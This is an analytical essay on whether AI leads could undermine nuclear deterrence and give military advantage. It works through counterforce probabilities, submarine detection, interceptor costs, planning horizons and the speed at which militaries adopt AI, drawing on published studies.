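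The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press conclude in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that nuclear deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. States protect these weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them and having a lot of them. According to their summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center), accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, better sensors are making hiding less effective, and cuts to arsenals since the end of the Cold War have reduced the protection that numbers provide.

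Their most striking figures concern silos. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90%. If an attacker aims one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 silos survive at the old accuracy and 20 at the new one. To match one modern warhead, the attacker of 1985 would have needed

ln(0.1) / ln(0.91) ≈ 24.4

or 25 warheads for every silo. The silos are as strong as ever in this comparison, and their owner is less safe only because the attacker's technology improved.

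Twenty surviving missiles could still destroy twenty cities. If an attacker fires two modern warheads at each of 200 silos, an average of two silos survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13%. Three warheads per silo raise that chance to 82%. Four raise it to 98% but require 800 warheads. These figures assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently and that the victim doesn't fire its missiles while the attack is on its way.

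Hiding nuclear weapons hasn't always protected them either. Lieber and Press note that for periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reports that a secret American study in 1983 found that, on optimistic assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States never attempted such a strike. Its leaders may have distrusted the estimates or had no wish to attack, and we can't tell from the history which it was.

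Lieber and Press expect the most powerful states to keep their nuclear forces safe enough to deter attack, while weaker states with small arsenals struggle to do so. If they are right, an arsenal that was sufficient twenty years ago may not be now, and the states furthest behind in technology will lose their deterrents first.

### A century of submarine research by 2040

Missile submarines are usually the hardest part of an arsenal to find, and Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO countries and Russia depend on them for deterrence. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. The next ten years would then bring a century's worth of progress at the old rate, so navies in 2040 would have sensors otherwise expected in 2130.

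The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, sensing science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the last submarine's service life, around 2080, before that submarine makes its first deployment. Engineers can update a submarine's electronics, but they can't replace its hull every few years.

Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, but they give a reason to take it seriously. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such materials could make it practical to put extremely sensitive magnetic detectors in the sea, where they might pick up a submarine's metal hull. Nobody has confirmed a breakthrough yet.

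A tenfold acceleration is a demanding assumption. Let f be the share of research time that AI can't shorten, such as building equipment and testing it at sea. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research could speed up by a factor of at most

1 / f

so a tenfold gain requires f to be no more than 10%. Pimpale's essay makes the same general point about military research, which he expects experiments to limit eventually. If sea trials and construction take up 30% of the time, the greatest possible speed-up is 3.3. The sensors of 2040 would then be those once expected in 2063, within the period the submarines were meant to survive. On these dates, sensing would have to advance more than five times faster than normal to overtake the last submarine's planned lifetime by 2040.

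Even a century of research might not make submarines easy to find, because faint signals fade with distance and the ocean is full of noise. The submarine's owner can also use AI, for instance to design decoys or choose patrol routes. An owner with equally good AI might keep its submarines hidden, while one with much worse AI would have to rely on the physical limits to detection.

Finding a submarine once is also not enough to destroy it. Radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions, and lasers can detect one up to 200 metres down in clear weather, according to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article for AI Frontiers. He thinks only underwater drones could follow it continuously. Suppose a submarine travels at speed v and a warhead destroys any submarine within a distance r. If the last sighting was t hours ago,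 the attacker needs roughly

(v × t / r)²

warheads to cover everywhere it could be. With illustrative values of 10 kilometres an hour and 5 kilometres, that is four warheads after one hour and 400 after ten. China has about 600 warheads in total.

The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same moment. If it has a 95% chance of locating each submarine, it has a 66% chance of locating all eight. A single missed submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

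### The price of an interceptor

A state that can't destroy every enemy missile might try to shoot down the ones that survive. Pimpale argues that AI could make this affordable. He thinks cost, not physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which gives the side building missiles the advantage. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the price of a missile stays the same, the advantage shifts to the side intercepting missiles.

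That is a hundredfold cut. In his article, Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could reduce the cost of military hardware by an order of magnitude, or about tenfold. That would lower the interceptor's cost only to $1 million, leaving the two sides' costs equal. In his longer essay, he refers to more than one order of magnitude.

His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21% to 22%. If AI made all of this free, the companies would still have 31% to 51% of their costs, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale argues that the savings could go further because the prices of the parts they buy also cover research, administration and sales. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain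 only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Savings on parts could allow a tenfold cut, but a hundredfold cut would probably also require much cheaper manufacturing.

The example also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If similar AI makes the rival's missiles a hundred times cheaper too, they cost $10,000 each and the ratio is back to ten to one. Cheap interceptors therefore help a state only while it is well ahead, as the relative view predicts.

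Then there is the question of how many interceptors each missile requires. If an interceptor costs c, k shots are needed for each object, and each missile releases one warhead and d decoys that look just like it, then

cost of stopping one missile = c × k × (1 + d)

Pimpale's longer essay says that the 44 interceptors the United States has now each work 55% of the time. At that rate, a 99% chance of hitting an object takes six shots. If interceptors worked 90% of the time, it would take two. With interceptors at $100,000, the costs are:

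| Decoys per missile | Interceptors that work 55% of the time | Interceptors that work 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 | $1.2 million | $400,000 |
| 4 | $3 million | $1 million |
| 10 | $6.6 million | $2.2 million |

At today's interceptor accuracy, one good decoy is enough to make a $1 million missile cost more to stop than to build. With better interceptors, it would take a few more decoys. Better AI might also distinguish warheads from decoys, but the rival could then develop better decoys, so this part of the contest could continue indefinitely.

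Interceptors can avoid decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning. They have to be close by, so most proposals put them in orbit, where at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. In *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, Felix Choussat says that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. Intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million, but few cost $160 million.

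In his longer essay, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $10 billion at his price per interceptor, not counting launches. By Choussat's figure, they could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s fired together from one place, and fewer missiles that burn out sooner. They would do better against missiles fired from sites far apart, since each group would meet a different part of the constellation. Such a system might stop what remained of an arsenal after a very effective first strike, but not a large, intact arsenal.

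### What a nearly perfect strike leaves behind

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, told Luisa Rodriguez that even a first strike that was 95% effective wouldn't change the geopolitical stakes. For example, if a strike destroyed 95% of China's 600 warheads, 30 would remain. A defence that stopped 90% of those would let three through on average, and would have only a 4% chance of stopping them all. A defence that stopped 99% would still leave a 26% chance that at least one got through.

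These percentages also assume that the attacker knows how many weapons there are. According to McGinnis-Welsh, the United States learned after the Cold War that its estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles had often been wrong by as much as 20%. AI could search satellite images far more thoroughly than Cold War analysts did, but it can't rule out weapons hidden in tunnels that nobody has noticed. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation against the real target.

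A state can easily add to this uncertainty. Mobile launchers are easy targets in their garrisons, but the state can move them onto roads and into tunnels. Choussat adds that a state could deliver nuclear weapons by bomber or coastal torpedo, or smuggle them in before a war. Missile defences would not stop most of these delivery methods.

Analysts disagree about how much uncertainty it takes to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes optimists who think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. This is close to Brodie's view that a good chance of retaliation is enough. The number n in the formula at the start also depends on the attacker. Choussat points out that a government that cares about its civilians has to be almost sure of escaping unharmed before attacking, whereas a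 more ruthless one might strike with a much smaller lead. A government that already expects to be attacked might also do so.

Pimpale adds that a disarming strike using very accurate missiles with small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. That would remove one reason for restraint, but it wouldn't help the attacker find all of the defender's submarines.

### Who could use the time

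Choussat accepts most of these obstacles and still expects nuclear deterrents to fail for states without good AI. He thinks an arsenal mainly gives a state time to develop its own AI and better ways of protecting its weapons. A state with no AI industry can make little use of that time, and he expects stronger states to overwhelm it eventually through better technology and greater industrial output.

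He therefore thinks the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has fewer warheads than Russia but has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but, in his view, almost no ability to compete in AI. He thinks smaller nuclear powers are the easiest to disarm.

Russia exposes a gap in Choussat's argument. He compares Russia's future with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which lost a long economic contest without losing a war. But the Soviet arsenal survived that collapse, and Russia still deters the United States with the weapons it inherited. A state can become poor and unimportant while its rivals remain unable to disarm it. The leader would then be far stronger but wouldn't have a decisive military advantage in the strict sense.

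None of this conflicts with Choussat's view that the threshold for cheap weapons is absolute, because a state may be able to kill millions and still be unable to protect its weapons from a more advanced enemy. However, cheap weapons such as an engineered disease could also protect a state whose nuclear deterrent was failing. To prove that states without AI will eventually lose all protection, he would have to show that a state leading in AI could find their secret laboratories as well as their missiles.

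### How large a lead, and for how long

The lead needed to overcome nuclear deterrence would be enormous by the usual military standards. For an average of one warhead to get through, a first strike and missile defence together would have to stop 98% of an arsenal of 50, or 99.8% of an arsenal of 600. Most leaders would want better odds. For a 99% chance that none of the 600 gets through, each warhead must have less than about a one in 60,000 chance of getting through, if the chances are independent.

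The lead would also have to last. Let B be the number of months the leader needs to build its satellites, interceptors and missiles once its AI is good enough to design them. The rival gets equally good AI L months after the leader, and then needs R months to design and deploy something that defeats the new system. The leader has an opening of

L + R − B

months, if that number is positive. The Trump administration's own estimate for its Golden Dome missile shield was three years, which Choussat considers generous. If B is 36 months and the rival can respond in 12, the leader needs to be more than two years ahead in AI. Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to break out, which with the same response time implies a lead of more than one to four years. With a lead of about seven months, roughly what it has over China now, the United States would have to finish the whole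 project in less than 19 months.

Some countermeasures don't require advanced AI, so a rival can start on them early. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China to roughly double its deliverable warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years. They also cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

Two things could make a shorter lead sufficient. The leader might hide its preparations, for instance by disguising weapons in orbit as a data centre, so that the rival wouldn't know it had to respond. AI might also help the leader build much faster than its rival, which would matter more than having the better model. If the leader needed 12 months to build and the rival needed 24 months to respond, a seven-month lead would create a window of 19 months. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that very fast progress in AI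 could open such windows. Delaney thinks China would probably notice American progress in time if it took months or years, but might not if it came in a sudden jump.

Lawfare describes a much more extreme possibility, Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If a state could do that in a few weeks, none of the countermeasures above would help much. The state would also meet both of Katzke and Futerman's conditions for a decisive advantage, which are a sudden leap and the defeat of nuclear deterrents. But it would still have to manufacture billions of drones and get them to their targets without the enemy noticing.

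Cheaper AI training would give very few actors the ability to carry out a disarming strike. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could plausibly attempt one, because a strike also requires a large nuclear arsenal and an enormous defence budget.

### Signs that a deterrent is failing

A government could test its own deterrent before a rival does. For a year, its navy could hunt its own missile submarines with the newest sensors and AI, without telling the crews when. The main measure would be how often the hunters knew where every submarine was at once, since finding most of them isn't enough. If this almost never happened, the submarines would be safe from anyone with similar technology, but if it happened for hours at a time, an enemy with equally good sensors might have an opportunity to strike.

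Missile defences need a similar test, in which the attacking side chooses the decoys, keeps them secret and fires several missiles at once. An interceptor that hits 90% of single targets on a known path may do much worse against ten missiles and forty unfamiliar decoys.

Governments would keep such results secret, so outsiders would have to look for signs of them in how states behave. Pimpale expects states that doubt their deterrents to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an attack, before anything has landed. More warheads alone would be weak evidence, since China has other reasons to expand its arsenal. It would be stronger evidence if a state that had relied on hidden submarines adopted launch on warning, or kept its mobile launchers dispersed all the time. Both are expensive or dangerous, and a false alarm under launch on warning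 could start a nuclear war.

This evidence would show what governments fear, which may differ from what their rivals can do. A state might put its missiles on high alert because it expects a breakthrough in submarine detection that never comes. The clearest sign that deterrence had failed would be a nuclear-armed state giving up territory, or accepting a change of government, because a rival had convinced it that it could no longer retaliate.

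## Planning, command and the time needed to use a lead

Planning seems to be the military use of AI that depends most on relative capability. A deceptive plan works only if the enemy fails to see through it, whereas a bomb that lands close enough to a building destroys it regardless of what the enemy's engineers are doing. Pruet and colleagues add that a small advantage in planning could suddenly become a large one.

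### Traps that only one side can see

A planner's horizon is the number of consecutive decisions whose consequences it can reliably work out, given its time, computing power and information. Pruet and colleagues point out that many military operations contain traps, which are moves that look good at first but turn out badly several decisions later. A trap's depth is the number of decisions before the move turns out badly.

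Suppose Army A leaves a port almost undefended, and Army B can either use the port or keep bringing its supplies along a slow road. Keeping the road scores 0. Taking the port goes like this:

| Step | What happens | B's score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B takes the port | +2 |
| 2 | A retreats further instead of fighting | +3 |
| 3 | B moves its fuel and ammunition to the port | +6 |
| 4 | A moves missiles within range of the port's only bridge | +6 |
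| 5 | A destroys the bridge and cuts B's troops off from their supplies | −9 |

A planner who looks three or four steps ahead expects to gain 6 points and takes the port. One who looks six steps ahead sees the loss and keeps to the road. A can use a trap of depth d against B if

B's horizon < d ≤ A's horizon

So a gap between the two horizons matters only if some trap lies beyond the shorter one but within the longer one. B still loses its supplies if it improves from two steps to four, but keeps them if it improves from four to five.

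A simple calculation shows how computing power enters. If every decision offers b options and a planner checks every sequence, looking h steps ahead means checking b^h sequences. A side with R times as much computing power can therefore look further ahead by

ln(R) / ln(b) steps

If each decision has ten options, a side with ten times its opponent's computing power can plan one step further ahead. In the formula, this gap depends only on the ratio of the two sides' computing power, so it stays at one step when cheaper computing lets both plan further ahead, as the relative view would predict. Real planners ignore most of the bad options. If only three options are worth considering at each decision, the same advantage gives about two extra steps.

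Pruet and colleagues' argument depends on how deep military traps usually are, but they give no measurements of this. If traps were never more than eight steps deep, an army that could look eight steps ahead would be safe from all of them, and the threshold would be absolute.

The useful depth of a trap may be limited, because a deep trap needs many predictions to come true. Suppose each step goes as A expects 90% of the time. A five-step trap then works 59% of the time and a ten-step trap 35%. In the example, A gains 9 points if the trap works and loses 6 if B keeps the port, so the trap is worth setting only if it works more than 40% of the time, which limits it to eight steps. But if A lost only 1 point when a trap failed, traps up to 21 steps deep would be worth setting. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to make it easier to produce large numbers of traps like these, which lose little if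 they fail.

### What a better planner can't know

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a short article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) doubts that even a perfect planner would win easily, arguing that armies learn to be unpredictable. If a defender tosses a coin to decide whether to guard the north road or the south road, an attacker with flawless judgement will still meet the defender half the time.

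Choosing at random is a good defense against an AI that predicts the enemy's choices, but a weaker one against traps. If Army B tossed a coin to decide whether to take the port, it would still take it and lose its supplies half the time, because it would still misjudge what the port was worth.

Weisiger's other arguments also apply to traps. Germany defeated France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had worked this out sooner, they might have surrounded the attacking army. He says an AI might have found the best available gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. He also expects a military AI, especially when an army first uses it, to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find and exploit.

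The enemy can also corrupt the information a planner starts from. ScienceBlog describes a RAND idea called "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to avoid passing satellites. An army that receives 20 reports of enemy launchers, each of which could be real or fake, faces about a million possible combinations. If it had to check every combination, it would need about a thousand times as much computing power to handle ten more reports. Approximate methods do much better than that, but no planner can work out facts that its sensors never collected.

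RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that the consequences of tampering with military AI will grow as commanders rely on it more. The army with the best planning system may therefore be harmed most if someone feeds the system false data.

### Who should make the decisions

Burdette and his RAND colleagues expect armies to keep wanting mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, rather than have an AI direct everything from headquarters, even if it could out-think every officer. According to ScienceBlog, their reason is that the main constraint on command is information, and faster thinking doesn't remove it. A company under fire and its headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and AI makes both more capable without giving either one the other's knowledge.

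Better communications could weaken this argument by letting headquarters see whatever the company sees. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) propose a more modest use of AI, which would condense field reports for headquarters and turn them into short, usable guidance for units in the field. Even this needs a working link, which an enemy with jammers will try to break.

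The finding matters for the relative view because two armies could get different results from equally good AI. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future Conflict with the United States* (2026) reports that some Chinese military researchers want mission command, but Beijing prefers central political control. If Burdette and his colleagues are right, China could catch up in AI and still use it less well in battle.

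AI can also cut decision times from days to minutes, according to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which recommends replacing a staff system that dates back to Napoleon with smaller staffs. How much this helps depends on how long the decision takes to carry out. Suppose an army takes two days to decide on an attack and three days to move its troops. If AI cuts the decision to ten minutes, the operation takes about three days instead of five. A better model that decides in one minute saves another nine minutes, which hardly matters when the troops need three days to move. It could matter a great deal in missile defence, where the action takes seconds.

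Recent American experience suggests that speed alone may not win wars. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler (2026) says AI systems significantly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but that this hasn't led to strategic success. One war isn't enough to prove the point, since the strikes might have failed to achieve their purpose for reasons that no planning system could fix.

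### A lead in models and a lead in the field

All of this assumes that the armed forces of the country with the best AI are already using it. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argued in June 2026 that the American lead over Chinese models is effectively meaningless militarily, because the lead is a matter of months and armed forces take years to absorb AI.

The Cipher Brief gives no measured adoption time, and its conclusion doesn't quite follow. If both armies take three years to adopt a new model, the one whose country is seven months ahead still gets each capability seven months earlier. In general,

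lead in the field = lead in models + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Slow adoption matters because when armies take years to adopt a model, their adoption times can differ by many months. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead in models but takes 48 months to adopt one, while the follower takes 36. The follower will then field its model five months before the leader does.

Armies also tend to replace equipment in batches. Suppose two rivals each install their country's newest model every R months, on unrelated schedules, and one country is L months ahead. As long as L is no bigger than R, the share of the time that the leading country's army has the better AI is

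1 − ½ × (1 − L/R)²

If both armies replace their AI every three years, a seven-month lead gives the leader's army the better AI 68% of the time. This rises to 91% if they replace it every year, and to 100% if they replace it at least every seven months. With three-year replacement, there is therefore a 32% chance that the leader's army has the older system when a war starts at a random moment.

A military may not be able to use its own country's best models. The Cipher Brief reports that Anthropic was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified American networks. Anthropic then refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Under its Pentagon contract, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, so troops can't build them into weapons or field equipment. An enemy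 would also try to cut the connection early in a war.

Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to the side that deploys them fastest, has the best operational data and connects them to its command systems. This is partly an absolute view because it sets a fixed standard for the model. But once both sides meet that standard, the advantage depends on how their organisations compare.

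### Eight bottlenecks in the American military

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examines why that kind of deployment is slow, using autonomous drones as a case study. He describes eight bottlenecks that keep the American military from using AI widely. He blames much of the problem on decades of military dominance, which left entrenched habits, slow politics and bureaucracy, and a weakened industrial base. Most of the AI the military uses today helps people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

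Steckler thinks a total war against an equally strong opponent would lower most of these barriers, because political leaders would pay for more research, shorten reviews and get officers at every level to accept new tools. But it wouldn't instantly create factories or replacements for Chinese drone components. The military would also have to rewrite its doctrine and training while fighting, and he warns that the next war might not last long enough for that.

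Planning tools avoid some of these problems because they are only software. Steckler agrees that software is simpler to build and spread, though it still has to work with old systems and overcome institutional inertia. He opposes cutting back on testing to get tools to soldiers sooner, because soldiers won't rely on tools they don't trust. He would keep the tests but modernise them.

### Which militaries gain

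The political scientist Michael Horowitz thinks the biggest obstacles are money and organisation. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he applies his "adoption capacity" theory, assessing what an innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He was writing about narrow AI, before ChatGPT, but his argument doesn't depend on the kind of model.

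His best example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but the navy was built around battleships and mostly wanted aircraft to spot targets for them. Britain lost its lead to Japan and the United States, which had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union spent decades trying to copy the carrier and failed, even though the concept was well known.

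Horowitz expects a military to adopt AI easily where it helps people do their existing jobs, as software that sorts drone footage does. He expects more resistance to autonomous aircraft, which may threaten the careers of the pilots who run an air force, and cites the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on a carrier. On this reasoning, officers will welcome an AI that drafts plans for them long before they accept the much smaller staffs that CSIS wants.

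He also argues that commercial technologies spread faster than purely military ones, which would make a lead in AI hard to keep. He thinks rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, have a strong reason to adopt AI because they can replace scarce soldiers with machines.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect a slower process. In *Engines of Power* (2023), they study how electricity changed armed forces and argue that general-purpose technologies have broad military effects that arrive after a long delay, and that countries with a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most. Pruet and colleagues attribute such delays partly to factories first using electricity as a direct substitute for their central source of mechanical power, and suggest that people may be making the same mistake with AI.

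These accounts can be reconciled, because equipment can spread quickly while the skill to use it spreads slowly. Horowitz notes that every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly. However, Ding and Dafoe's point about industry favours the United States and China, while Horowitz warns that leading militaries often struggle with disruptive change.

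RAND's Matan Chorev is more pessimistic about smaller countries than Horowitz is. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, he says emerging powers will fall further behind because none of them has the chips, money, talent and energy to develop frontier AI. His argument is strong on who can build the best models but weaker on who can use a good one, since running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it.

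### How an opponent's response shrinks a lead

Weisiger argues that first-mover advantages in military AI will be smaller than people expect, because any technology that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jammers and with nets, which require no AI. The side leading in AI would have to keep replacing the machines it lost, so its manufacturing capacity would limit how much its AI could achieve.

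Weisiger thinks the gap would be much wider against an army that had never adapted to modern warfare. He also expects armies to gain many of the benefits of speed well before AI matches general human intelligence. An advanced army with ordinary AI might therefore be fairly close to one with the best AI.

His argument is weakest if progress is very fast. Ukraine and Russia had months to counter each new drone. If an army introduced ten new weapons in the time its enemy took to counter one, the enemy's ability to adapt would offer much less protection.

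### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Past adoption times date from when people did all the work, and AI could shorten future ones. It could write the software that connects a new model to an old radio, clean up the data or train the operators. Suppose adoption takes 48 months, including 18 for software. If AI made the software work ten times faster, the total would fall to about 32 months. To get the total below a year, the army would have to speed up training, procurement and doctrine too.

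The lead could also grow if AI speeds up research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP, an American research organisation, examined their claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. Opinions differ widely on how AI will affect science as a whole. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also quote two sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, who say AI could slow science down by making wrong theories useful for longer.

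On the relative view, a decisive lead would require faster adoption as well as faster research. If a laboratory makes a decade's progress in a year but its country's army still takes four years to use any of it, a rival has four years to steal the results, copy them or prepare a defence.

Slow adoption also weakens the absolute view, because an actor that can afford a model may still be years from using it. In the invented example of falling training costs, 36 actors could afford the fixed capability after three years. If each actor needed three years to put it to use, only the original five would have it working by then, and the 36 would be ready in year six.

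Slow adoption mainly affects armies. A criminal group has no doctrine to rewrite or procurement office to go through, so it can start using a new model for hacking the day it comes out. Governments therefore have more time to prepare for a rival army than for a small group that needs only a laptop. If adoption gets faster, a short lead will become more valuable, and newcomers will turn cheap models into usable weapons sooner.

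### Timing the journey from release to use

Defence ministries could replace much of this guesswork by recording when the developer released each important model, when a unit first used it in operations, and when half of the units that needed it had it. If the American military typically got models to half of those units within six months of release, a seven-month lead over China would be worth having. If it took four years and China took three, the United States would gain more from fixing its procurement than from a slightly better model.

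Pruet and colleagues propose a related measure for emergencies, "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government deciding to use its country's computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. A country with many scattered data centres could have a long latency.

Researchers could measure trap depth in war games by hiding traps of known depth in the scenarios and giving teams different generations of AI. The teams would need incomplete and sometimes false reports, because complete information would make deep planning look easier than it is. If newer models kept avoiding deeper traps and winning more games, an army would need near-frontier AI to plan safely. If the results levelled off after a certain depth, a model a year or two old might be good enough.
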